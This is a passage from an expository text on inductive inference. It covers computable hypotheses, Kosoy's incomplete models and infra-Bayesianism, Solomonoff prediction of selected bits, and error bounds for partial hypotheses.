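Even where the loss of accuracy is tiny, the learner cannot express the truth. Suppose a coin's bias is Chaitin's constant. The data eventually count heavily against every fixed rational bias, while the hypothesis behind Laplace's rule, that the bias is a random number between 0 and 1, continues to predict well. The learner can in effect treat the bias as an unknown real number, but it has no hypothesis that fixes the bias at Chaitin's constant from the start. Similarly, if physicists had a theory of the kind Geroch and Hartle imagined, which derives a constant of nature from the halting problem, the learner could learn the constant's digits from measurements but could not represent the derivation.

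### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A law of motion usually leaves the starting state open, but an ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities for every reading, including those that depend on the starting state. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) proposes replacing single probability measures with sets of them. Each set contains every measure that satisfies some partial description of the world and is convex, meaning it includes all weighted averages of its members.

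The doubling map shows how a partial hypothesis can separate a law from its starting state. If the instrument records the first two binary digits of x at each step, the first digit of each reading repeats the second digit of the previous one. The law requires this repetition but doesn't restrict the new digits. A program can easily check whether a string of readings obeys the law, but some measures that satisfy it are incomputable, such as the measure for a system that starts at Chaitin's constant. An incomputable world can therefore satisfy a computable partial hypothesis exactly.

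Kosoy proves that, for any countable collection of such sets, there is a method whose forecasts converge to every set in the collection that contains the true measure. The convergence is weaker than in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Kosoy later extended the approach to decisions under the name infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian learner chooses the action whose worst expected result across the measures in the set is best.

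Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that Solomonoff's predictor, once rescaled, can also learn computable patterns that determine only some of a sequence's bits. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026), Bauwens and Kuznetsov report that they could not find a public version of one proof on which this result depends. They also give bounds on how quickly the predictor learns, measuring the error at each bit by the probability it gives to the wrong value.

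If a k-bit program generates the entire sequence, the errors add up to at most about 0.69k. When the program fixes only some of the bits, the errors on those bits can add up to infinity. The sum of their squares is finite, but the bound Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove grows roughly like 4^k. That bound is far too large to be useful for a pattern that takes 100 bits to describe, and they do not know whether a much smaller one holds.

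They prove a far better bound for classification, where the learner sees an item and must predict its label. Their example is distinguishing black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be very complicated. If the rule runs within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the squared errors grows only slightly faster than k³, however the films are chosen.

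Kusum proves a result for partial hypotheses that put limits on probabilities, using the predictor with a reflective oracle. Suppose a rule requires the probability of a 1 to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the predictor gives 0.7. We can construct a second predictor that makes the same forecasts but replaces any outside the range with the nearest limit, here 0.6. If the true probability is within the range, each such correction gains at least 0.03 bits on average. The corrected predictor belongs to the same class, so if it has weight 2^-100, its total gain is at most 100 bits. The expected number of rounds in which the original predictor gives 0.7 or more is therefore at most about 3,000, for any data source whose true probabilities obey the rule.

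Partial hypotheses do not restore everything that a learner loses when it is restricted to computable measures. For example, a partial version of the aliens' claim about their box is that nobody will see a program stop after the box has answered "never halts". But a box that always answered "halts" would also satisfy this claim.
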